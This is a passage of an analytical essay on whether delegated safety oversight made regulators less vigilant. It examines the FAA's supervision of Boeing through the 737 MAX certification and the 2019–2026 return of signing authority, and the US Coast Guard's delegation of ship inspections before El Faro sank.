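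The joint panel believed that closer FAA involvement would probably have led to a safer design. If the agency's technical staff had known the details of MCAS, they would likely have demanded an issue paper, the document in which the FAA and a manufacturer work out how to handle an unusual feature. A stabilizer normally trims an aircraft so that the pilot doesn't have to hold a constant force on the column. MCAS used it to change how the column felt, which the regulations had not anticipated. The panel thought an issue paper would probably have revealed that the stabilizer could overpower the elevator, which the pilot moves with the column. The panel made these judgments after two accidents, when it already knew which system to examine.

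### The office that oversaw Boeing

The Boeing Aviation Safety Oversight Office was responsible for supervising Boeing's ODA and for making the findings the FAA had kept. DOT OIG counted about 40 people there in 2015. When the Joint Authorities Technical Review examined it in 2019, the office had 45 people and Boeing's ODA about 1,500. Of the 45, only 24 were engineers, 6 of them senior. The office covered five families of airliner (the 737, 747, 767, 777 and 787), with two technical staff assigned to each.

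The Special Committee counted 1,004 engineering unit members at Boeing, or about 42 for each engineer in the FAA office. In 1992, the ratio for new transport aircraft was 11 to one. Comparing the two exaggerates the change, because they cover different groups of people and because the FAA no longer aimed to supervise each individual under the ODA system. Still, 42 people is a lot for one engineer to keep track of while also reviewing the documents for a new flight control system.

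Some of the technical staff were new engineers with little airworthiness experience, and the joint panel could not determine how experienced the 18 working-level engineers were. Any beginners among them would have needed training from the six senior engineers, who were already short of time. The panel concluded that shortages in the office may have left too few FAA specialists on the MAX, and that some engineers knew little about key technical parts of the programme. The Department of Transportation OIG found in 2021 that engineers in the office still had trouble balancing certification against oversight. The panel's figures date from two years after the certificate and don't include a turnover rate, so they cannot show whether new staff had inherited a laxer standard from the people they replaced.

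The office's structure may have made it harder for the FAA to notice problems. Under Boeing's procedures, a unit member with a question had to try to resolve it inside the ODA before involving the FAA's specialists. Boeing allowed direct contact only on technical points, to clarify a documented FAA method, and the unit member then had to send the ODA a summary of the conversation. Dostert contrasts this with the older system of individual designees, in which the FAA's engineers assessed each person and heard from them directly. He adds that managers at the engine maker General Electric said the FAA had told them to keep their representatives from calling because the local office had no time to answer.

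FAA leaders argued that the agency could not do much more of the work itself. Dan Elwell, then its acting administrator, told Congress that taking back all the delegated work would require 10,000 engineers and $1.8 billion. Dostert disagrees, writing that the FAA certified the 757, 767, 747-400 and 777 with fewer people in its Seattle office than it later had, and that senior managers created the separate Boeing office to get Seattle's engineers off the "critical path" of certification. If he is right, the shortage resulted from a management decision. His comparison is weaker than he suggests, though, because on the 747-400 the FAA was already delegating work its engineers did not understand.

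Dostert also offers the account closest to acclimatization. He traces the FAA's failure to the unprecedented safety of the decade after it expanded delegation, which in his view changed the agency's culture. The long run of good results persuaded managers that they could remove checks, and they began to concentrate on helping industry get products to market quickly. Dostert worked inside the agency and saw some of this. But he also writes, citing an unnamed source, that senior managers' bonuses depended partly on meeting industry's schedules. Such bonuses would have given managers a reason to loosen oversight whatever the accident record.

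### Pressure on Boeing's representatives

Delegation works only if employees who sign for the FAA can refuse to sign. The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure describes a 2016 survey in which 39 percent of Boeing's representatives reported undue pressure. In a separate survey, 54 percent of FAA certification staff thought the agency's use of delegation was inappropriate. Both figures reflect opinions at one moment, so they can't show whether pressure was growing or delegation was becoming less appropriate. "Undue pressure" can mean anything from a manager's impatience over a deadline to a threat.

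Other evidence supports the first figure. The FAA's Boeing office interviewed unit members, made a formal finding about undue pressure and required Boeing to correct it. The Joint Authorities Technical Review saw signs of undue pressure on the MAX and attributed it to conflicting priorities. In February 2021 Boeing agreed to pay $1.21 million to settle two FAA cases, both of which included allegations that it had pressured unit members or interfered with their work.

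Boeing also had a commercial reason to avoid drawing attention to MCAS. Dostert, citing testimony to the House, writes that Boeing had promised Southwest Airlines aircraft that its 737 pilots could fly without new training, and faced a $280 million penalty if they needed it. A new system that pushed the nose down automatically might have led the FAA to require simulator sessions.

### A deceived regulator or a lax one

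The House committee's majority staff blamed regulatory capture at the FAA, faulty assumptions by Boeing's engineers and a lack of transparency by its managers. Boeing and the FAA could both call the MAX compliant, and the staff took this as proof of a broken system. The two senior Republicans, Sam Graves and Garret Graves, read the June 2020 timeline differently. In a statement published by AJOT, they said that the FAA had followed its process and that the assumptions behind some decisions now needed another look.

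The Special Committee took roughly the same view. It found that the FAA had chosen an appropriate level of involvement, and it warned against dismantling delegation, which it considered important to the safety record. It wanted better handling of human factors and cumulative changes, and better communication between Boeing and the FAA. The Joint Authorities Technical Review took a position in between. It held that extensive delegation does not by itself compromise safety if the regulator stays engaged, but that on MCAS the FAA knew too little and was too little involved to judge Boeing's work independently.

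The inquiries reached different verdicts, but none found that the FAA broke its own certification rules. The Department of Transportation OIG concluded that the FAA and Boeing had followed the established process, but that weaknesses in the FAA's guidance had still led to a "significant misunderstanding" of MCAS. The House staff treated this compliance as evidence that the rules were flawed, while the Special Committee treated it as evidence in favour of the people applying them.

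Boeing's silence about the low-speed version of MCAS makes it harder to attribute the FAA's approval to habituation. A regulator can check as carefully as it ever did and still approve a dangerous design if the applicant leaves out the dangerous part. An FAA engineer who never saw the low-speed version had no chance to react to it.

Some of the weaknesses did not depend on what Boeing withheld. The four-second assumption came from the FAA's own guidance. The agency accepted a hazard assessment in summary form, late in the programme. Its flight-test staff knew about the new MCAS, but the information did not reach the engineers who needed it. Delegation also made it easier for Boeing not to disclose the change. If the FAA had still been responsible for approving the flight-controls plan, Boeing would have needed its approval for an updated version, and would have had to disclose the change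 or knowingly submit a misleading document. After the transfer, Boeing employees were responsible for insisting that the plan be accurate.

This evidence does not establish that familiarity had made the FAA's engineers less demanding. Only two remarks bear directly on motive. The manager's remark about resources and schedule suggests that workload was the reason. The Special Committee's remark about growing comfort could reflect either familiarity or justified confidence, and it described a project that the Committee thought the FAA had handled well. To distinguish familiarity from justified confidence, one would need to know whether the FAA engineers who had worked longest with Boeing asked fewer questions than newcomers did.

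The FAA's response to the first crash is a partial test of acclimatization, since an accident should make a habituated regulator pay closer attention. On 7 November 2018, nine days after the Lion Air crash, the agency ordered changes to the flight manual that directed pilots to the runaway-stabilizer procedure. DOT OIG found that the FAA fully understood Boeing's safety assessments of MCAS only after that accident, so the crash did prompt a closer look. But the FAA let the aircraft keep flying until 13 March 2019, three days after the second crash. Dostert claims that the Seattle office's analysis had shown the FAA should ground the MAX, and that its acting manager had sent the analysis to senior managers in Washington. He contrasts this with 1979, when the FAA grounded the DC-10 after a crash in Chicago until it knew the cause. The comparison is weak because the accidents were forty years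 apart and the FAA had different leaders and different evidence. But his account does suggest that in 2018 the engineers closest to the problem were more alarmed than the managers who made the decision, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that the agency as a whole had stopped reacting.

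## Boeing's signing authority withdrawn and restored, 2019 to 2026

After the second 737 MAX crash, the FAA withdrew Boeing's authority to issue airworthiness certificates for new MAX aircraft. FAA inspectors issued every one from November 2019 until the agency returned that authority to Boeing in July 2026. A habituated regulator would eventually relax its oversight again, but so would one that saw Boeing's factories improve. The evidence the FAA had each time it moved to relax oversight distinguishes the two explanations.

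### Which certificates the FAA took back

The FAA left Boeing's ODA in place and withdrew only its authority to sign certificates for two families of aircraft, the MAX on 26 November 2019, while it was still grounded, and the 787 on 15 February 2022. According to *FAA Gives Boeing Back The Power*, a post on the travel blog View from the Wing, the agency said in 2019 that it would keep signing the MAX certificates itself until Boeing had "fully functional quality control and verification processes".

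| Period | Who certified new 737 MAXs | Who certified new 787s |
|---|---|---|
| Before 26 November 2019 | Boeing's ODA | Boeing's ODA |
| November 2019 to February 2022 | FAA | Boeing's ODA |
| February 2022 to September 2025 | FAA | FAA |
| 29 September 2025 to 19 July 2026 | FAA and Boeing, in alternating weeks | FAA and Boeing, in alternating weeks |
| From 20 July 2026 | Boeing's ODA | Boeing's ODA |

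*FAA Letting Boeing Resume Clearing 737, 787 Jets to Fly* (2026), a Bloomberg story reprinted in Claims Journal, wrongly places the withdrawal after an accident in January 2024. By then the FAA had been certifying every new MAX for more than four years.

Boeing lost its authority to sign 787 certificates because of production faults rather than design faults. The 787's fuselage is built in sections, and workers must fill any gap between two sections that exceeds 0.005 inches. According to the DOT Office of Inspector General's audit *FAA's Oversight Processes for Identifying and Resolving Boeing Production Issues* (2024), a joint FAA and Boeing review found excessive gaps in 2014, but the reviewers did not consider them significant because Boeing was correcting them before delivery. Boeing began finding unacceptably large gaps again in 2019, and from 2020 it paused deliveries for a total of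 nearly two years.

Manufacturers are supposed to perform a first article inspection, which checks a part from the first production run against its design. The auditors found that only one of the 787's seven fuselage sections had passed a complete inspection. That section was also the only one with no reported manufacturing errors. One supplier first performed the inspection on the 534th section it built. The FAA manager who oversaw 787 production did not know that Boeing had used sections without complete inspections. But the FAA didn't require its staff to review these records, so this is evidence that it lacked a check, rather than that it had relaxed one.

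### What the 2020 Act changed

In December 2020, two years after telling the FAA to make full use of delegation, Congress passed the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act, which limited what the agency could delegate in design work. Maria Cantwell, the Senate Commerce Committee's senior Democrat, summarised the main restriction in an April 2025 letter (Senate Commerce Committee, 2025), writing that the FAA could not delegate certification tasks for safety-critical design features until it had reviewed and verified every assumption about how people would behave. The FAA's approval of MCAS had rested on untested assumptions of this kind.

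The Act also barred the FAA from approving new airliner designs that lacked certain crew-alerting functions if the manufacturer applied on or after 27 December 2020 (Federal Register, 2025). It ordered an expert panel to review companies that held ODAs and required the FAA to eliminate or minimise companies' interference with unit members.

The rules against interference were slow to take effect. The FAA issued its notice on interference in September 2022, more than 20 months after the Act. Boeing proposed changes to its manual that December, but they did not require the company to report key details of an allegation, and the FAA did not enforce the requirement to do so. Boeing published the approved version in June 2023. Until then, Boeing took almost six months on average to tell the FAA about a case. Afterwards it took no more than seven days, though it still left out details the agency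 needed.

The FAA then became the main source of delay. By the time of the 2024 audit, it had closed 14 of 34 allegations of undue pressure, after an average of 335 days each. The other 20 had been under review for more than 454 days on average. In September 2023, the agency added an extra layer of review, which extended its deadline from 30 days to 75. The delays look like a procedural and staffing problem, since the FAA would probably not have added a second set of reviewers if it had stopped caring about undue pressure.

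The Act makes it harder to interpret this period as a recovery. The FAA chose to take back the authority to issue airworthiness certificates, but Congress imposed the tighter rules on design work, so those rules are weak evidence of how the agency would have responded by itself.

### The first attempt to give the authority back

In August 2023, FAA officials who oversaw Boeing asked their superiors to let Boeing's ODA issue 737 and 787 certificates again. The official who drafted the request said that the quality of Boeing's aircraft had improved steadily over more than 900 FAA inspections. The DOT Office of Inspector General ran a regression on the 737 data the official had supplied and found that the average number of issues per inspection had risen by 0.091 a month, or nearly 3 per aircraft between December 2020 and July 2023. The FAA had done only three inspections of the 787.

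The managers who backed the request did not know that another FAA group had open investigations into undue pressure. They considered the final inspection the point when unit members were most likely to be pressured, because it is the last step before Boeing can deliver a plane. When auditors asked for the FAA's criteria for returning the authority, the agency said it had some but could not produce them.

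This episode is the strongest sign of acclimatization in the Boeing record. Less than four years after the withdrawal, the people closest to the inspections saw improvement where their own figures showed none. However, the rise in findings may partly reflect better inspection, since inspectors who look harder also find more, and a straight line through 32 months could hide a late improvement. If anything, the rise is evidence against the idea that the inspectors themselves had grown less attentive. The managers were the ones who wanted to stop, and senior officials at the agency had still not approved the request in January 2024.

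### The door plug and the reports of 2024

On 5 January 2024 a door plug, a panel that fills an unused exit, blew out of Alaska Airlines Flight 1282 shortly after take-off from Portland, Oregon. Boeing had delivered the plane, a 737-9 MAX, about two months earlier. Workers at its factory in Renton, Washington, had opened the plug to replace damaged rivets, and a photograph in the accident investigators' preliminary report shows it closed again with no bolts in three visible places. The supplier had shipped the fuselage to Renton on 20 August 2023, the same month as the FAA officials' request.

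The FAA was then certifying every new MAX, so its own staff had cleared this one. The agency had kept the final signature, but that did not protect the passengers from a fault that arose earlier on the production line.

The FAA responded much faster than in 2018, when it let the MAX fly for four and a half months after the Lion Air crash. The FAA's *Updates on Boeing 737-9 MAX Aircraft* (2024) shows that the agency grounded 171 aircraft the next day and stopped Boeing from expanding MAX production that month. It put more inspectors in the factories and spent six weeks auditing Boeing and Spirit AeroSystems, the fuselage supplier. The audit found problems in manufacturing process control, parts handling and storage, and product control, and the FAA gave Boeing 90 days to write a plan for fixing them. The faster response does not fit an agency whose reactions were weakening with each accident.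 It does not prove that the FAA had become more vigilant, however, because a missing panel is easier to act on than a disputed software fault.

In February 2024, the expert panel that Congress ordered in 2020 issued 15 findings and 31 recommendations on Boeing's safety culture and the FAA's ability to oversee it. The panel concluded that Boeing's ODA still made retaliation against unit members possible, which affected how well they could do their work.

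In October the inspector general's office published its audit, which showed that frequent checks can still be shallow. Over three fiscal years the FAA had performed more than 300 audits of Boeing's factories and suppliers, when its policy required 54. Yet inspectors mostly chose what to examine, and a senior official told the auditors that new inspectors often have narrow experience and pick the processes they already know. Inspectors seldom came unannounced or outside the weekday first shift. The FAA's database recorded a process only if an inspector found something wrong with it, so the agency could not tell which of the more than 6,800 processes in the final assembly of the two aircraft had never been examined.

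Repetition also seems to have made the FAA less strict about the problems it found. Inspectors recorded 107 failures of inspection and testing at the 737 factory but classed only 3 as systemic, the classification that requires Boeing to look for root causes. At least three times, they accepted "institutionalized inertia" in a supplier's way of building as the explanation for its repeated failures, then accepted corrective actions that did not address that inertia. The auditors mostly blamed vague guidance and a database that could not match similar cases, which would produce the same pattern. The audit contains no earlier figures to show whether inspectors had once been stricter.

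The auditors made 16 recommendations. In the thirteenth, they asked the FAA to set "specific and measurable" criteria that Boeing must meet before regaining delegated authority, with input from the team that oversaw Boeing's ODA. The FAA agreed to all 16 and set 30 September 2025 as the date for the thirteenth.

### The return, in alternating weeks

Boeing's whole ODA came up for renewal first. In 2022 the FAA had extended it for three years instead of the usual five. Ian Won, who managed the office overseeing Boeing, had written that the agency would expect proof of improvement on interference, independence and other matters before the next renewal. Cantwell asked in her letter whether Boeing had met those conditions and what the criteria were for returning further authority. In May 2025 the FAA renewed the ODA for three years from 1 June.

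On 26 September 2025 the FAA (2025) announced that Boeing could again issue certificates for some 737 MAX and 787 aircraft, starting on 29 September. Boeing's unit members and FAA inspectors would issue them in alternate weeks. The agency cited a thorough review of production quality and said the change would free its inspectors to watch critical stages of assembly. *FAA restores Boeing's ability to certify Max jets for flight*, an Associated Press story in The Independent, reported that some critics questioned how far Boeing had reformed. Earlier that month the FAA had proposed $3.1 million in fines for alleged violations that included the door plug blowout.

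In October the FAA raised its limit on 737 MAX production from 38 to 42 a month (Yamat and Funk, 2025, *FAA allows Boeing to increase 737 Max production*). Early in 2026 the agency's administrator, Bryan Bedford, still thought Boeing "needs to do more" before it regained full authority, according to Airways' *FAA: Boeing Not Cleared for Full Authority Despite Progress* (2026). He also wanted government inspectors to work deeper inside the factories instead of signing off at the end.

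On 17 July the FAA (2026) announced that Boeing would issue all MAX and 787 certificates from 20 July. It reported "comparable production quality findings" over the previous eight months, whether Boeing or the FAA had issued the certificates.

### What the comparison can show

The FAA's announcement does not define a finding, so the comparison could mean two things. If findings are faults that inspectors caught at the final inspection, Boeing's unit members reported about as many as the FAA's did, which is useful to know. If they are faults that the FAA found elsewhere in the factory, the result is of little use, because mechanics have no reason to work differently depending on who will sign for the aircraft.

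On the first reading, the design has merit because both groups of inspectors received aircraft from the same factories, so a gradual change in production quality would affect both about equally. A year-to-year comparison would not have controlled for such a change. The trial also addressed managers' 2023 argument that the FAA could not judge Boeing's measures against undue pressure until Boeing's employees were inspecting again.

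But similar counts show only that the two groups performed alike, not that the aircraft were good, since both groups could have found many faults or missed the same ones. The door plug blowout also makes the FAA's own inspections a doubtful standard for comparison. Everyone involved knew whose week it was, and Boeing had a strong commercial reason to be careful during the trial. If the company had any say in when an aircraft was inspected, it could also have scheduled problem aircraft for one group's weeks. Eight months also allowed each group only about 17 weeks, too few to reveal much about rare, serious faults.

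The FAA did not publish counts, a margin within which it would treat results as comparable, or separate results for the 737 and 787. The alternating weeks lasted more than nine and a half months, but the FAA's announcement refers to eight months without explanation. Neither of its announcements lists the criteria the inspector general had asked for, although the trial began one day before they were due. The FAA may have set criteria internally, but unless they are published, outsiders cannot know whether it defined "comparable" before or after seeing the results, or what result would have kept the authority with the government.

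In a more demanding test, FAA inspectors would have re-examined a random sample of aircraft that Boeing had just cleared and counted what Boeing's people had missed. The agency could still do this. Since July it has had no signing weeks of its own to compare with Boeing's, so a decline in the unit members' thoroughness would now be harder to see.

The best argument for the FAA's decision, which does not depend on the trial, is that final inspection comes after thousands of assembly steps, many of which leave nothing for an inspector to see. The agency itself had certified the Alaska Airlines aircraft. If it moves those inspectors to earlier stages, where they can watch the work, scrutiny per aircraft could stay the same or rise. Bedford promised as much in July. Checking whether it happened would require figures for inspector hours in the factories before and after the change, which the FAA's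 announcements do not give.

### The MAX 7 and MAX 10

Design approval has followed a different course from the signing of individual aircraft. On 3 August 2026 the FAA approved the MAX 7, the smallest model, after what it called almost a decade of review. The FAA (2026) said it had performed or directly reviewed significant work on flight controls, system safety assessments, human factors and crew alerting, including the areas it had delegated or neglected on the first MAX. It also required new flight-control software, a changed alerting system and a redesign of the engine anti-ice system, which could overheat the engine inlet.

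The FAA approved the MAX 10, the largest model, on 20 October. It was the first commercial aircraft to go through the full requirements of the 2020 Act, according to Military Aerospace's *FAA certifies Boeing 737 MAX 10 as airlines prepare for deliveries* (2026), and its test programme took more than 2,000 flight hours. Centre for Aviation's *US FAA certifies 737 MAX 10* (2026) reports that the FAA required an enhanced angle-of-attack system before approving the aircraft. AVweb adds that airlines must install the improvements on existing MAXs by October 2029. The retrofit would extend the correction of a weakness exposed by the first MAX, in which a changed system relied on an old sensor.

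This is good evidence that scrutiny of the MAX's design recovered, but it is harder to say how far. The FAA has not said what share of certification plans it kept, so there is no figure to compare with the 87 percent it had delegated on the first MAX. "Directly reviewed" could mean anything from repeating an analysis to reading it. KSL's *FAA clears the way for airlines* notes that Boeing had once expected to deliver the MAX 10 in 2023 and now expects to start in 2027, but this delay is weak evidence of closer scrutiny because some of the time went on Boeing's own redesigns.

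The evidence is more mixed for faults in aircraft already in service. In 2023 an engine safety device released smoke into the cabin of one MAX and the cockpit of another. FAA accident investigators wanted temporary changes to take-off procedures, but a review board with the final say refused because another team feared that the changes would add to pilots' workload. The board ordered a redesign instead. According to the Spokesman-Review's *Government watchdog urges FAA to address Boeing Max engine issue*, the inspector general found in April 2026 that the board had followed policy but had not addressed all of the investigators' concerns. As in 2018, some of the agency's specialists were more worried than the people who made the decision, though this time there was a safety argument for the decision.

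Political pressure now favors faster certification. On the day the FAA approved the MAX 10, Transportation Secretary Sean Duffy told CNBC that Boeing could certify an aircraft in Europe in less than half the time it took in the United States, and that Americans had to move faster to compete, according to Formosa Deportiva's *Boeing wins FAA approval for 737 Max 10 after years of delays*. He may have meant European approval of aircraft that the FAA had already examined, which would take less time. If the agency's reviews get shorter, his call for speed will explain the change more simply than acclimatization.

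Boeing's return to signing also reaches beyond what the trial tested. The comparison cannot have included the MAX 7 or MAX 10, which did not have design approval while the weeks alternated, or deliveries from Boeing's new 737 line in Everett, Washington. The FAA is at least treating that line as new. *Boeing clears key regulatory hurdle* (Johnsson and Ostrower, 2026) reported on 23 November that the agency had added the 737 to the Everett factory's production certificate but still had to finish an audit before Boeing could deliver aircraft from there. The inspector general is examining how the FAA oversees Boeing, other manufacturers and their suppliers, according to the German trade-press article *US-Verkehrsministerium lässt FAA-Aufsicht über Boeing untersuchen*.

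## Ship inspections handed to classification societies, and the loss of El Faro

A classification society is a private body that sets technical standards for ships and surveys ships to check that they meet them. Shipowners pay for the surveys, but unlike many of the FAA's designees, the surveyors do not work for the company they are checking. Since the mid-1990s the US Coast Guard has let societies do most of the inspecting on many American cargo ships. El Faro, one of those ships, sank in a hurricane on 1 October 2015, killing all 33 people aboard. Investigators found that Coast Guard inspectors were often badly placed to judge the societies' work, though it is less clear that delegation was the cause.

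### The Alternate Compliance Program

American cargo ships need a Certificate of Inspection from the Coast Guard. Classification societies surveyed many of the same ships, and owners complained about paying for duplicate inspections. The Coast Guard responded in 1995 by starting the Alternate Compliance Program, according to *Steam Ship El Faro (O.N. 561732) Sinking and Loss of the Vessel* (2017), the report of its Marine Board of Investigation into the accident. Owners who join can obtain the certificate based on a society's inspections, but only the Coast Guard can refuse or revoke it.

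Before the programme started, Coast Guard officials compared their rulebook with that of the American Bureau of Shipping (ABS), which classes 92 percent of the American deep-draught fleet. The officials and ABS staff concluded that ABS's rules and the international conventions covered most federal requirements, and they wrote a "U.S. Supplement" to cover the rest. The Coast Guard and ABS were supposed to update it every year, but the version in force when El Faro sank dated from April 2011. A Coast Guard official told the Marine Board that his office was "strained by resources". The workload had also grown, because the programme had expanded from one society to five by 2017, each with a supplement to review.

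The Coast Guard still examines each ship once a year, mainly to confirm that the classification society is doing its job. Its inspectors walk through the vessel, check certificates and crew documents, watch emergency drills and verify the security plan. The National Transportation Safety Board's accident report, *Sinking of US Cargo Vessel SS El Faro* (2017), compares the scope of this examination to that of the Coast Guard's checks on foreign ships in American ports. The tenth of enrolled ships with the highest risk scores get another examination after six months.

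The programme also reduced what the Coast Guard recorded. When inspectors found a defect on an American ship outside the programme, they issued a form and logged the defect in a database that tracked the repair. On an enrolled ship they told the society's surveyor instead, and policy made the form a "last resort". Most defects that Coast Guard inspectors found on enrolled ships therefore never reached the database. When the agency detained a foreign ship, it asked whether the ship's classification society should have caught the fault, and it carried out extra examinations on ships whose societies had many such failures. It had no equivalent system for American ships.

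### Why El Faro sank

El Faro left Jacksonville, Florida, for San Juan, Puerto Rico, on the evening of 29 September 2015. The captain steered slightly south of the usual route to avoid a storm, but the storm also moved southwest and strengthened into Hurricane Joaquin. During the night two of his officers called him to suggest moving further from the storm, but he kept to his course.

The wind pushed the ship over to starboard, and water entered a cargo hold through an open hatch. Cars broke loose there, and the NTSB thought they probably damaged a seawater pipe. The captain then turned so that the wind would push the ship the other way and his crew could close the hatch. The new lean to port starved the engine of oil, and the ship lost propulsion. It drifted side-on to the waves, took on water through its ventilation openings and sank about an hour and a half later.

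The NTSB attributed the loss to the captain's failure to avoid the hurricane, his use of outdated weather information and his late decision to muster the crew. It also blamed poor oversight by the ship's operator, TOTE. Its statement of probable cause does not mention the Alternate Compliance Program. The board found no evidence that the hull had failed before the ship sank, and it ruled out the boilers and steering as factors.

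The Marine Board put more weight on inspection. It thought water had probably also passed through deteriorated internal structures and leaking seals on the doors between holds. It listed the Coast Guard's habit of reporting defects to surveyors by word of mouth among the factors behind the flooding, because this left the ship's condition poorly documented. But its evidence about the seals and structures came largely from El Faro's sister ship, El Yunque, and one party called the inference speculative. The Coast Guard defended the inference by arguing that the ships were similar in age and had the same operator and route.

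Stricter inspection might have slowed the flooding, but it probably would not have saved the ship. The Marine Board concluded that El Faro could not have survived uncontrolled flooding of even one hold in that weather. The case is therefore weak evidence that delegated inspection sinks ships. It is more useful as evidence about the inspections, because the accident led investigators to examine them closely.

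### What the surveyors and inspectors checked

ABS surveyors visited El Faro seven times in 2015. In January, a surveyor found two frames in a ballast tank detached at one end, with fractured welds. The surveyor recommended repairs but did not require temporary ones, so TOTE could wait for a survey due in February 2016. At annual surveys, ABS staff normally looked into the ventilation trunks through a small port. They were expected to climb inside only at the five-year survey, which was last done in January 2011.

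In September 2015, about three weeks before the sinking, an ABS surveyor approved repairs to leaking boiler tubes. She told the Marine Board that she had not tested a boiler before. ABS required surveyors to complete two "repair tasks" to qualify, but these could involve piping, machinery or structure. The Marine Board found that the Coast Guard would have required its own inspectors to have far more training for such work.

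The Coast Guard last examined El Faro in San Juan on 6 March 2015 and found one deficiency. El Faro was a steamship, but the machinery inspector had not yet qualified on steam. The inspectors used a checklist dated 1999. They did not have the crew operate the lifeboats in the water, although Coast Guard procedures required it.

The Coast Guard and ABS had each left the lifeboat test to the other. ABS's checklist assigned it to the Coast Guard, and ABS did not require a launch. An inspector who had examined El Faro testified that the local Coast Guard office had stopped doing the test because guidance on foreign ships warned that it was dangerous. The inspector also saw no "real need" to lower the boats all the way to the water, since ABS was supposed to lower them. The test would probably not have changed the outcome, because the crew were unlikely to be able to board or launch the open boats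 in the hurricane.

This is the clearest example in the case of delegation reducing scrutiny. Having a second checker was enough to reduce it, even if no one had lost interest in the ship or forgotten how to test a lifeboat.

Something similar may have happened in 2014, when TOTE installed six large tanks for carrying fructose. An ABS surveyor attended, but nobody changed the ship's approved stability documents, and an ABS engineer later testified that ABS should have evaluated the added weight. Coast Guard inspectors did not attend and did not note the change at their next annual examination. The empty tanks weighed only about 0.5 percent as much as the empty ship, so the omission was more a sign of how the checks worked than a danger.

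### When specialists looked again

The Coast Guard has a small headquarters team of travelling inspectors who are experts in particular kinds of ship. They started attending examinations of high-risk enrolled ships before El Faro sank, and local offices had been asking them for help with substandard ones since early 2015. So part of the agency had noticed a problem before the accident. El Faro was due to join the high-risk list for 2016, which was still awaiting approval at headquarters when the ship sank.

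After the accident the team widened its review. The ships had appeared from their records to be in full compliance, but inspectors found several in very poor condition. Owners scrapped three of them, and the Coast Guard barred two more from sailing until their owners fixed serious faults. The NTSB counted 15 enrolled ships with safety deficiencies. A later check of Coast Guard records, cited by the Marine Board, found visits to only 10 enrolled ships, and most of the others belonged to a separate military programme.

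These visits come close to a proper test of the societies' work, because experts re-examined ships that others had cleared. But the team had mostly chosen ships for their age, record or type of engine, so the results don't represent the whole fleet. The NTSB's conclusion that "many" enrolled ships were probably substandard goes somewhat beyond what that sample supports. A broader measure comes from 2016, when local officers issued 13 no-sail orders among the 110 dry cargo and vehicle-carrying ships in the programme, about 12 per 100. The Coast Guard had not tracked the rate before, so it is unclear whether it had risen.

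Inspectors could judge the same ship very differently, as they did with El Yunque. The ship had been in the programme since 1999 and on the high-risk list since 2014. On 15 December 2015 the Coast Guard found that pipes in its firefighting systems were missing or badly corroded, and forbade it to sail. An ABS surveyor cleared the order the next day after watching repairs and allowed more time for further work. A week later Coast Guard inspectors in Jacksonville found clogged sprinklers and fractured pipes. The system failed four more tests before they accepted it on 26 January.

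On 1 February travelling inspectors hammered on the inside of one of the ship's ventilation trunks and made a hole in plating that should have been watertight. The local commander phoned and ordered them to stop because the test exceeded the scope of the company audit they were there to do. An ABS surveyor later testified that samples of the other trunks were in good condition. Inspectors in Seattle went on to find corrosion and holes in several of those trunks, and TOTE sent the ship for scrap.

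### Whether delegation cost the inspectors their skill

Inspectors learn what a badly maintained ship looks like by conducting full inspections. Those who mostly check certificates and watch drills get less practice, and may eventually be unable to tell a careful survey from a careless one. Regulatory acclimatization could then occur even if inspectors remained as suspicious as ever, because they would no longer be able to challenge the classification society's work.

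Some evidence supports this account. The NTSB found that a lack of guidance, experience and qualification requirements had degraded inspectors' knowledge. In *Action by the Commandant* (2017), Admiral Paul Zukunft, the head of the U.S. Coast Guard, admitted that the Coast Guard had "not sustained the proficiency" needed to oversee third parties. Joint visits would have let inspectors learn from surveyors and judge them firsthand, but both inquiries found that such visits were rare. The most direct claim of a decline comes from a commentary in the trade publication Marine Link, which said that joint inspections had "atrophied over time" but did not base this on a count of visits.

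Several other causes fit the evidence at least as well. By September 2016 the American fleet had 39 active steam-powered cargo ships and 228 diesel ones, so inspectors would have had fewer chances to qualify on steam even if the Coast Guard had delegated nothing. The agency made the problem worse in 2012 or 2013 by closing its centre of expertise on older ships.

The Coast Guard had also never taught its inspectors some of the skills they lacked. To judge a society's work, inspectors need to know its rules and how to audit an organisation, as well as how to recognise corrosion. The Marine Board found that the agency had never set up the planned joint training course for inspectors and surveyors, did not train its inspectors as auditors and set no minimum qualification for examining enrolled ships. A later National Academies report repeated the finding that field inspectors were sometimes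 unfamiliar with the programme's requirements. In these respects, the agency had delegated the work without preparing inspectors to supervise it, so they had not lost these skills through delegation.

The evidence on turnover is weaker. In 2012 the Coast Guard abolished the post of liaison officer, the societies' single point of contact, and split the duties among several people. The Marine Board also found that the local officers with power to stop a ship often lacked the inspection experience to overrule a society quickly. These officers also faced commercial pressure, because federal law reserves routes such as Jacksonville to San Juan for American ships and few were available. But both inquiries mainly described inspectors in 2015 and 2016, and showing that experience had declined would require comparing them with the inspectors of 1995.

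The strongest objection to blaming the Alternate Compliance Program is the sinking of the bulk carrier Marine Electric in 1983, 12 years before the programme existed. At that time the Coast Guard had delegated only some certificates to ABS. A Marine Board found that ABS had surveyed the ship badly, and that Coast Guard inspectors had missed the faults because they lacked training and experience. The NTSB treated this as a warning that went unheeded. It also shows that inspectors could already be unfit to check a society's work, so the programme may have prolonged or deepened their inexperience but did not create it.

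That earlier board recommended that the government stop delegating such examinations. The Commandant refused, arguing that poor surveys of one ship did not justify abandoning a system that Congress had "authorized and encouraged", and the agency then delegated more. Congressional encouragement and industry's wish to cut costs explain this expansion more directly than acclimatization does. Still, the accident revealed the weakness without producing a lasting increase in scrutiny, as one might expect of an acclimatized regulator.

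El Yunque further complicates the skill argument. Ordinary inspectors in Jacksonville found the sprinkler failures, and the Marine Board credits local inspectors in Seattle with finding much of the corrosion, although the NTSB credits the travelling team. If the Marine Board is right, staff without special expertise could find serious faults once they looked hard enough. They probably looked harder because a nearly identical ship had sunk, which gave them good reason to suspect faults.

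Another reason for caution is that El Faro had been in the programme for less time than the inquiries reported. Both dated its enrolment to 27 February 2006, but Zukunft corrected this to 21 December 2010, less than five years before the sinking. Any deterioration that took longer than that to develop began while the Coast Guard was still responsible for the full inspections.

### Reforms since 2017

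In December 2017 Zukunft accepted most of the Marine Board's recommendations on oversight. He kept delegation itself, writing that such programmes had gone "from an option to a necessity". His reply promised that the Coast Guard would:

- train senior inspectors in auditing and in overseeing third parties, and refine a new course on steam plants;
- replace the societies' separate supplements with a single one;
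- record defects on enrolled ships in its database, so that it could follow their repair;
- create a way to withdraw an individual surveyor's authority;
- publish an annual report on American ships, with figures on each society's performance.

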